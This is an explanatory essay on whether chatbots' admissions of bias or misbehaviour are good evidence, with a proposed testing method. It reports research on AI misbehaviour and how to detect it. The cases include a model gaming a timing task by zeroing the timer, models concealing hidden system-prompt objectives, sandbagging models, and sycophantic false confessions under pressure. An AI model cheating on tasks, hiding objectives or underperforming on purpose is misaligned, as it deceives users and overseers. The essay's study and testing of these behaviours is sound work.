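When the researchers asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were false, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored model. A chatbot's admission that it has just said something untrue can therefore be good evidence, even if its developers trained it to say it. The researchers also found several ways to get more of the withheld facts out of the models. The best ones worked on much larger Chinese models too, but none stopped the falsehoods completely.

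These results are the best argument for continuing to question a chatbot after an evasive answer, because a questioner who suspected these models of holding something back would have been right. But the models were holding back historical facts, which they had read about in their training text. A model can judge its own answer about Tiananmen Square just by comparing it with what it has read. That comparison doesn't show who decided to censor the subject or why.

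The models may also lie less often than these results suggest. The researchers chose the questions with the least accurate answers from a set of 960, so the rate of falsehood in the test is much higher than a typical user would see. This doesn't affect the main finding, which is about what the models could recognise afterwards.

### Rewarding a confession separately from the answer

Developers could try to make admissions more reliable through training, and OpenAI described one method in December 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, an extract from an MIT Technology Review article, explains that the model first does its task and then writes a confession describing how it did it. The researchers reward the confession only for honesty and don't penalise the model for what it confesses. If an admission reduced the reward for the task, training would teach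 the model not to confess. Boaz Barak of OpenAI compared this to a tip line where criminals can report themselves, collect the reward money and serve no jail time.

The researchers tried this with GPT-5-Thinking, on tasks designed to make it lie or cheat. In one, they asked for code that would solve a maths problem in nanoseconds, which is impossible. The model set the code's timer to zero so that no time seemed to pass, then explained this in its confession. It confessed to bad behaviour in 11 of the 12 sets of tests. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes the false-negative rates as low, meaning that the model seldom failed to confess when it had misbehaved.

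Besides a low false-negative rate, we need a model that rarely confesses to things it didn't do. A Slashdot commenter objected that if you ask a model to say it cheated, "it'll happily do so." Tests designed to make a model cheat can't rule this out, because a model that confessed to everything would pass them. Rewarding honesty should also discourage false confessions, as long as the scorer can recognise them. That is fairly easy when the cheating is in the code. It would be much harder if the model confessed that its training had given it a political bias, because the scorer would need to know whether it had.

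### Learning when there is nothing to confess

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) measured false confessions directly. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. In half, the model gave a wrong answer and admitted this when asked, and in the other half it gave a right answer and confirmed it. They then gave the model longer tasks, some with a hidden objective in the system prompt and strict instructions not to reveal it. In one task, the user wanted flights for a group of visitors, and the hidden objective was to book only American Airlines, even though it cost far more.

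Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a hidden objective. After the training, it admitted to the objective in nearly every case where it had one, and falsely claimed to have one in only 0% to 1% of the cases where it didn't. Even at 1%, an admission was nearly 100 times as likely when the model had a hidden objective as when it didn't. The model still pursued the hidden objective after the training.

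The effect depended on the model admitting that a statement was false when it already believed so. In another version, the researchers used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong and trained it to call its wrong answers wrong. Because the model took those answers to be true, it was now denying what it believed, and most of the benefit disappeared. When they trained it to stand by its mistaken answers instead, much of the benefit returned. The method seems to teach a model to report what it believes, so it can't make the model report facts it never knew.

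In these tests, the model could read the objective in its system prompt. Li and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for objectives that a model acquires through training. The method also made the model less likely to follow the system prompt when a user's instructions conflicted with it. It did so 61% of the time, compared with 72% before.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to report what training had done to them. They trained hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that made each copy describe its own behaviour. When they attached the add-on to the 56 AuditBench models, which had not been used to train it, 50 described their traits correctly at least some of the time, although they had learned to deny them.

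The add-on also produced many false reports. When the researchers attached it to two sandbagging models, 33.0% of the responses described some form of sandbagging, only 2.1 times the 15.8% for AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. With the add-on, ordinary Llama often claimed behaviours of the models used in the training. An extra round of training that favoured accurate reports over invented ones helped, but Shenoy and colleagues still describe the false-positive rate as high.

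The two methods may differ because they teach a model to do different things when it has nothing to report. In half of Li and colleagues' examples, a model correctly stood by its answer. In Shenoy and colleagues' training, every copy had some behaviour to describe, so the add-on may have learned to report one even when there is none. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and it is much easier for a model to report an instruction in its system prompt than an effect of its training.

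The add-on also revealed habits more readily than aims. Shenoy and colleagues attached it to a copy of Llama that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in preference models through 52 habits. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of these habits with the add-on and 2 without it. It never reported their shared objective, which was to get higher scores.

### Training a model to report what changed its answer

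Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, built a training method on removing a possible cause and seeing whether the answer changes:

1. They gave a model a question along with some outside information, such as an answer suggested by the user. The model had to answer and then state which information, if any, it had relied on.
2. They asked the same question four more times without the suggestion. If the model had accepted the suggestion but gave the same answer no more than once without it, they counted the suggestion as influential. If it gave that answer at least three times anyway, or had not accepted the suggestion in the first place, they counted it as not influential. They dropped the remaining cases.
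3. They corrected the model's statement about what it had relied on, left its answer alone and trained the model on the result.

The comparison in the second step provides the known fact, so no person has to judge whether the model's explanation sounds right. The model can also pass without introspecting. The table shows how often four small models credited the user's suggestion when it had changed their answer and when it hadn't.

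| Model | Before training: true / false reports | Ratio | After training: true / false reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% / 1% | – | 86% / 14% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81% / 21% | 3.9 | 94% / 14% | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 34% / 14% | 2.4 | 93% / 20% | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 44% / 19% | 2.3 | 81% / 12% | 6.8 |

In all four models, true reports rose by more than false ones, and in two of them false reports fell. To test whether the models were just learning to write such statements, Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the same statements but shuffled which answers they went with. The model then said the suggestion had influenced it in 22% of the cases where it mattered and 22% of the cases where it didn't. It admitted influence more often than before, but its admissions didn't help distinguish the two kinds of case. Training a model to confess therefore makes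 its confessions better evidence only if the training also shows it, from checked cases, when a confession would be false.

The ratios are high partly because one kind of case is easy to judge. If the user suggests a wrong answer and the model gives it, the suggestion was probably the cause. When the trained Qwen3-8B's answer matched the suggestion, its accuracy on whether the suggestion had mattered was about 77%, averaged over cases where it had and cases where it hadn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

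The training taught models to report the influence of users, search results, tools and other AI systems, and some of this carried over to other kinds of information. But Qwen3-8B's average accuracy barely changed, from 62% to 63%, for notes in the system prompt, where operators of commercial chatbots put their instructions.

Without such training, current chatbots are poor at reporting whether a user's suggestion changed their answer. Zhou and colleagues tested eleven leading models, and nine of them said the suggestion had influenced them in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini said so in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. GPT-5.5 did better, with 55% and 23%. A user who asks one of these models whether a suggestion changed its answer will usually learn little from a yes or a no.

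### Confessions under sustained argument

None of these experiments measured true and false confessions under the repeated questioning and argument common in the public cases. Cooney and colleagues asked direct yes-or-no questions, and Prasanna and colleagues asked open ones. Zhou and colleagues had the user state a suggestion once. Li and colleagues asked a series of four questions, but the questions were fixed, and the pressure came from instructions to conceal.

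Sheshadri and colleagues came closest. They had one model question another over several turns and push harder when it resisted. However, they used these conversations as training material, not to measure how often models confess. The questioned model's instructions also always gave it the trait it was asked about, so the experiment had no innocent subjects, whereas Kassin and Kiechel's had only innocent ones.

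The human results suggest that argument would produce more confessions, both true and false, and make each one weaker evidence. Models may not follow this pattern. In Tran's trivia experiment, a small model's agreement was better evidence when the user also told it that it was wrong, though this may not hold for questions about the model's own training.

Researchers could repeat Russano and colleagues' experiment with models. They would question copies with and without a trait, calmly in some conversations and with persistent argument in others, and compare the four confession rates. Suitable models are already available. Sheshadri and colleagues have released all 56 of theirs, and anyone can download the original Llama to use as the model without the trait.

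## How to check what a model has admitted

In November 2025 TechCrunch reported on users who had got chatbots to "admit" to sexism. KnowTechie's *AI won't admit it, but it probably is biased* retells two of the cases. In one, ChatGPT insisted that a man had written a joke. When a user named Sarah Potts pressed it about sexism, it produced a long confession about male-dominated engineering teams, which researchers attributed to its habit of agreeing with users. Its earlier assumption that the writer was a man was better evidence of bias, because Potts hadn't yet accused it of anything it could agree with. One guess about one joke is still weak evidence, but anyone could paste in unsigned jokes by men and women and count how often ChatGPT guesses that a man wrote them.

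In the other case, a developer known as Cookie came close to running a proper test. She suspected that the AI assistant Perplexity doubted her work on quantum algorithms, so she changed her avatar to a white man. But she then asked whether it had been ignoring her because she was a woman, a question that already contained an explanation. Perplexity reportedly said it doubted that a woman could "possibly understand quantum algorithms". If she had instead sent the same work under both avatars and compared the replies, she would have learned whether Perplexity treated the two users differently.

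The same approach works for claims that are harder to check. One example, prompted by Claude's November 2026 account of its bias on Israel and Palestine, is the claim that a model treats UN reports critical of Israel more harshly than comparable reports. Nobody has published a full check of this claim, so all the counts for it below are invented.

### Stating the claim so that it could fail

"More harshly" is too vague to test, because almost any summary will seem harsh to someone. A testable version might be that, when asked for a 200-word summary of an attached UN report, the model adds criticism of the report or its author that isn't in the text, and does so at least 10 percentage points more often for reports critical of Israel than for matched reports critical of other governments. The tester should write this down before starting. If the gap turns out to be 3 points, the claim has failed,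 regardless of the model's admission.

This version misses some kinds of unfairness, such as leaving out a report's main victims. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of news summaries, measures how well a summary covers the people and groups in its sources and whether it keeps the same sentiment towards them. A tester could add both measures, but should choose them before running the test, because someone who tries ten measures and reports only the worst result will usually find a bias.

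The matched reports should come from the same part of the UN, have a similar length and date, and make similarly serious accusations. Some should criticise Western governments. If they are all about countries such as Iran and Myanmar, the test can't show whether the model gives special treatment to Israel in particular or to any American ally.

Controversy is harder to match. Reports on Israel attract a lot of published criticism, so a model that repeats such criticism wherever it exists would include more of it when summarizing these reports, even if it didn't treat Israel differently. If the tester matches the reports on controversy, the test shows whether Israel gets special treatment. Otherwise, it shows whether people who ask for these summaries get harsher ones in practice.

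### Asking without an accusation

The tester can begin by asking the model, in 50 new chats with memory switched off, whether it summarises critical UN reports on any country more harshly than those on other countries. The question doesn't name Israel, so the model has to bring it up unprompted. Suppose it does so in 4 of the 50 chats.

Checking a model's admission would take more than one chat. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that giving a model a popular political quiz once did not reliably measure its position, and that the language of the questions and the wording of the instructions could change the result. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots. They asked each question three times, always in a new chat, and turned off memory where they could. Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social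 network Gab, changed its answer on 42.5% of the questions.

Brookings also shows how easily a neutral procedure can turn into pressure. When a chatbot refused to answer, the researchers told it up to five times to choose one of the options. Most answered after one or two reminders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept refusing, and when it did choose, it sometimes said it was picking arbitrarily because they insisted. An answer obtained this way is a kind of concession, so testers should record refusals as refusals.

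Even a polite framing can change a model's answers. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, told Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to act as a friend in a casual conversation. On seven topics, such as cats versus dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took 93% of the time on average. When it was simply asked to say whether it agreed, the figure fell to 5%.

No wording is completely neutral, however. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put partisan survey questions to six models. When the user gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points when the user began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", but rose by only 10 to 17 points when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.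 The tester should therefore ask the question about UN reports as several kinds of user and publish the results for each.

If the model often named Israel in these chats, argument alone couldn't explain its admission, though it might still be repeating articles about chatbots. If it didn't name Israel, that wouldn't show the admission was false, because models tend to describe themselves too favourably when nobody presses them.

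### Pressing in both directions

Next, the tester argues with the model in 100 new chats, insisting in 50 that it is too harsh on UN reports critical of Israel and in the other 50 that it is too soft on them. The two sets of chats should be as similar as possible in number of messages, tone and strength of argument. People who don't know the purpose of the test could rate the arguments beforehand.

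Buchan used this two-sided design on 25 topics. Llama had a fairly stable preference for books over films. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better, and it usually disagreed when the user said that films are better. Testing only one side couldn't have distinguished this preference from flattery.

The invented counts for the UN reports are below, along with three other accusations that serve as controls.

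| What the user insists on, in 50 new chats each | Chats in which the model concedes |
|---|---|
| It is harsher on UN reports critical of Israel | 42 (84%) |
| It is softer on UN reports critical of Israel | 33 (66%) |
| It is harsher on UN reports by women (known to be false) | 36 (72%) |
| It is harsher on UN reports from Geneva than from New York (known to be false) | 10 (20%) |
| It often exceeds the requested length (known to be true) | 45 (90%) |

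The model can't be both harsher and softer on the same reports by the same measure, so at least one of the first two charges is false. The model therefore concedes a false charge about Israel in at least 66% of chats. Buchan likewise uses the lower of the two rates to measure how far a model agrees with both sides.

If the model had conceded the first charge in 84% of chats and the second in 10%, we could rule out that it agrees with whatever it is accused of. Its answers about itself would be stable, as Llama's were about books. They could still be wrong, perhaps because more people have written that chatbots favour Israel than that they favour its critics.

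### Pressing a charge known to be false

A control accusation, which the tester knows to be false, shows how readily the model confesses to things it hasn't done. Outsiders don't know how a company trained its commercial chatbot, so it is hard for them to find a charge that is definitely false. Testers can solve this by accusing the model of a behaviour they can count.

To check the charge about women, the tester could give the model the same little-known reports with a man's name on half the copies and a woman's on the rest. If the model adds criticism equally often to both halves, either the charge is false or the bias is too small for the test to detect. The tester would need to choose the reports carefully. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), which swapped politicians' names in sentences, rejected any sentence that gave away the original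 person or contained details that wouldn't fit someone else.

The false charge must also be about as believable as the real one. Llama agreed with falsehoods such as a flat Earth less than 6% of the time, even under the friendly prompt that made it agree about both cats and dogs. A false charge that absurd would make almost any model look hard to persuade. In the invented results, the odd charge about Geneva gets few confessions and the familiar charge of sexism gets many. People often accuse chatbots of political bias too, so the sexism charge is the fairer comparison.

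With that control, we can put a limit on the likelihood ratio of the admission about Israel. We don't know how often a model that really had this bias would admit it, but the rate can't exceed 100%. If a model without the bias would admit it about as often as this one admits the false charge about women, then

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 1.39

An admission can therefore raise a 50% probability of bias to 58% at most. With only fifty chats, the false-confession rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%, which puts the maximum likelihood ratio between about 1.2 and 1.7.

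The model admits to exceeding the length limit, the charge known to be true, in 90% of chats. This is a rough estimate of the top of the fraction, so the ratio is about 0.90 ÷ 0.72, or 1.25. The same control also helps detect a model that denies everything. When Buchan altered Llama's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, the model also became less likely to agree that the Earth is round.

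The 42 concessions about Israel all come from one model, which will tend to respond to the same argument in the same way, so counting them as 42 independent pieces of evidence would be a mistake.

### Comparing the summaries

So far the tester has learned very little about UN reports beyond what the model admits, and needs to look at summaries to test the claim itself.

General tests of political bias can't replace this step. The Washington Post's 2026 test sorted chatbots' answers to political questions by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Gab's Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. Yet in the Brookings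 quizzes, Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots. Gab may have changed the model between the tests, but Arya could also respond differently to open questions than to multiple-choice quizzes. We couldn't work out from either result how Arya summarises a UN report.

For the UN claim, suppose the tester finds 20 matched pairs of reports. With web search turned off, the tester attaches each report in full and asks for ten summaries of it, each in a new chat, for a total of 400 summaries.

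The repeats are necessary because models distort some of their summaries of almost any text. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the older models it tested changed the framing of a text, for example from neutral to negative, in 14.5% to 16% of their summaries of interviews and product reviews. One small model did so in 34.5%. At a 15% rate, someone who requested five summaries would have a better than even chance of getting at least one with altered framing.

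Scoring the summaries is the hardest part. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used a quick automatic method. It had models write neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports from centrist outlets, then calculated whether each summary was more similar to left-leaning or right-leaning coverage of the same event. The better summaries were closer to the left-leaning coverage. But a similarity score doesn't show whether a model added criticism, which is what this claim is about.

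Human raters need rules that suit the task. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) has rules for news about Israel and Palestine that list portraying Israel as an "occupation" as a sign of bias against it. A faithful summary of a UN report on the occupied Palestinian territories could hardly avoid the word. Raters of such a summary should judge what the model added, not whether the report itself is fair.

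Ideally, the raters also wouldn't know which country a summary was about. But to check whether a criticism comes from the report, they have to read the report, which reveals the country. One way round this is to split the job between two groups. The first marks every critical remark about the report or its author in summaries with the names removed, and the second checks those remarks against the full report.

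An AI model could do some of the scoring, but its scores need checking too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a test in which GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed even though one sounded helpful without doing what the user asked. A reply that discusses the controversy around a UN report instead of summarising the report might pass in the same way, so scorers should put such replies in their own category.

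Suppose the model adds criticism to 31% of the summaries of reports on Israel and 12% of the others. The gap of 19 points is well above the 10 that the tester specified. Two or three unusual reports could still produce that gap, so the tester should also compare the pairs. Suppose the report on Israel got more added criticism in 16 of the 20 pairs and less in the other four. If the two kinds of report were equally likely to get more, the report on Israel would get more in 16 or more pairs only about 0.6% of the time.

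If a model with the bias would produce such a result half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.006, or roughly 85. That raises a 50% probability of bias to about 99%, whereas the admission alone raises it to at most 58%. After the comparison, the admission adds less than half a percentage point. However, the calculation accounts only for chance. Poorly matched reports could produce the same gap, so critics should be able to see the list and propose replacements.

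### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the person behind their survey questions, 94% of 353 replies said it was a researcher, pollster or academic, and many cited the multiple-choice format. In 75% of cases, the models also predicted that this person would want the answer Democrats prefer. The researchers conclude that tests of political bias partly measure how models adapt to the supposed tester.

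The study's own results limit how much of the models' left lean can be explained by their trying to please a researcher. The answers hardly changed when the user claimed to be a student doing homework, and they moved only slightly to the right for a retiree or an "ordinary American". If pleasing a researcher were the main cause, the answers should have changed more. But the questions still looked like a survey, so the models may not have believed what the user claimed.

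A request for a summary looks more like everyday use. The tester can make it more natural by varying the wording and asking for other documents. Each chat is separate, so the model has no record of the tester's 400 similar requests. It could still recognise a well-known report, or a test that its developers had used in training. If recognition makes its summaries less biased, the test will understate the bias in everyday use, so finding no gap is weaker evidence than finding one.

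### From a bias to its cause

Even a clear gap between the summaries wouldn't show that Western media or a company's instructions caused it. The tester can narrow down the causes by changing one condition at a time.

| Change | Likely explanation if the gap disappears |
|---|---|
| Attach the report instead of only naming it | The model didn't have the text and filled in from what it knew about the controversy |
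| Turn off web search | The search results supplied the criticism |
| Remove the author's name | The model was reacting to the author's reputation |
| Use the developer interface, without the chat app's system prompt | The company's instructions for the app contributed |

Removing the author's name follows the design of *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), in which four models rated 4,800 statements, first with no source and then with various true or false ones. DeepSeek's model agreed 85% with one argument for Taiwan's independence when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". For statements about the war in Gaza, the effects of nationality were small and inconsistent. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) attributed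 the same motions to different parties to see whether a model's vote changed. A tester could present the same UN report as the work of the UN, as the work of a university, or with no named author.

Company documents can suggest other causes. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists principles for political topics and examples of the character traits that the company rewards in training. Claude should try to present several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus, which might lead it to add critics' views to a summary. It should also generally avoid "unsolicited judgment", so an unrequested attack on an author would contradict the company's stated aims. The published examples don't mention Israel or the UN, but the list is incomplete.

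The tester can check the first principle by asking Claude about other UN reports that are just as controversial. If Claude adds objections to anything contested, it should add them about equally to those reports. If it doesn't, the difference needs another explanation.

A company's documents show how it wanted a model to behave, but the model may behave differently. Anthropic says its system prompt is "not a foolproof method". Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. But the 2025 version of the test mainly covered US politics and assessed one reply at a time, so a high score is weak evidence about how a model handles UN reports.

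If the gap persists after every change in the table, training is the most likely remaining cause. Only the company can test this further, by running the same comparison on copies of the model saved before and after each stage of training, but even that wouldn't show whether anyone intended the result.

Two explanations of Grok's politics show what evidence of intention looks like. The Decoder noticed that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights that matched Elon Musk's, and inferred that someone had deliberately intervened. This is possible, but the match alone doesn't prove it. Brookings had better evidence of intention behind another of Grok's answers, because it came from Musk himself. In July 2025, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the response idiotic and promised to "fix in the morning". The next day, a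 new version of Grok named low birth rates instead.

### A check in five minutes

Someone who has just got an admission from a chatbot can do a much smaller version:

1. Open a temporary chat without memory or custom instructions, and send the original request again with no complaint. See whether the fault comes back.
2. Open another temporary chat, describe the same behaviour and accuse the model of the opposite bias just as firmly.
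3. If it agrees with that too, ignore both admissions. If it refuses, the first admission is worth a little more, but the repeated fault is still the better evidence.

The presenter in TWiT's November 2026 test similarly told GPT-6 the same made-up story twice, once as Alex, who had cancelled on a friend's birthday dinner, and once as Jordan, the friend. It blamed Alex both times. But when he objected as Alex, without adding any facts about the dinner, GPT-6 softened its verdict until it said Alex was "only slightly" more in the wrong. Users should watch for gradual retreats like this as well as outright reversals.

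### What to publish with a quoted admission

A journalist who quotes an admission should give readers enough information to repeat the conversation and judge it:

- the exact model and version, the date, and whether the journalist used an app or the developer interface
- the settings, including memory, custom instructions, web search and any system prompt
- the full transcript from the first message, with any attachments
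- the number of attempts, including those in which the model denied the charge
- a reply from a person at the company, or a note that nobody replied

The number of attempts behind a quoted admission is easy to leave out, and it can change what the quotation means. If a model admits a charge in only 5% of chats, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one admission. A reader who sees only the chat with the admission will think the model admits the charge readily.

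In *It's a feature, not a bug*, an article for the Reuters Institute, the media consultant Ramaa Sharma quotes ChatGPT as saying that "Western, white, male, English-speaking voices dominate" its training data. She sensibly warns that this isn't a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson and compares it with an Oxford academic's view, but she doesn't give the model version or her exact question. The academic's explanation, that a model inherits the biases of its sources, would have supported the point without the quotation.

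Larger studies can leave similar gaps. Illingworth points out that the UNESCO report on pushback tested 15 models but named only two and gave no results for each model, so readers can't tell how their own chatbot behaved. His own test is small enough for a journalist to copy. He tried three false claims about climate change on three chatbots, using three kinds of pressure, for 27 conversations in total. Brookings published every response and noted which chatbots were free versions.

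The journalist should ask the company about things the chatbot can't know, such as whether its engineers can reproduce the behaviour and whether any instruction covers the subject. The headline should also describe what happened. "Claude agreed after four objections that it favours Israel" is clumsier than "Claude admits bias", but it shows readers how the journalist got the quotation.

### What a researcher can add

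A researcher should publish the claim, the matched reports and the scoring rules before collecting any summaries. The full test would cover several models, languages and kinds of user, with pressure in both directions. It would also include control accusations that independent raters find about as believable as the real one. The researcher should report results for each pair of reports, because 400 summaries of 40 reports are not 400 independent pieces of evidence.

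With an open model, the researcher can also measure both parts of the likelihood ratio directly, by pressing one copy trained to be biased against UN reports on Israel and one without that bias, and counting how often each admits to it. Outsiders testing Claude or ChatGPT have to estimate these rates from how the model responds to other accusations.
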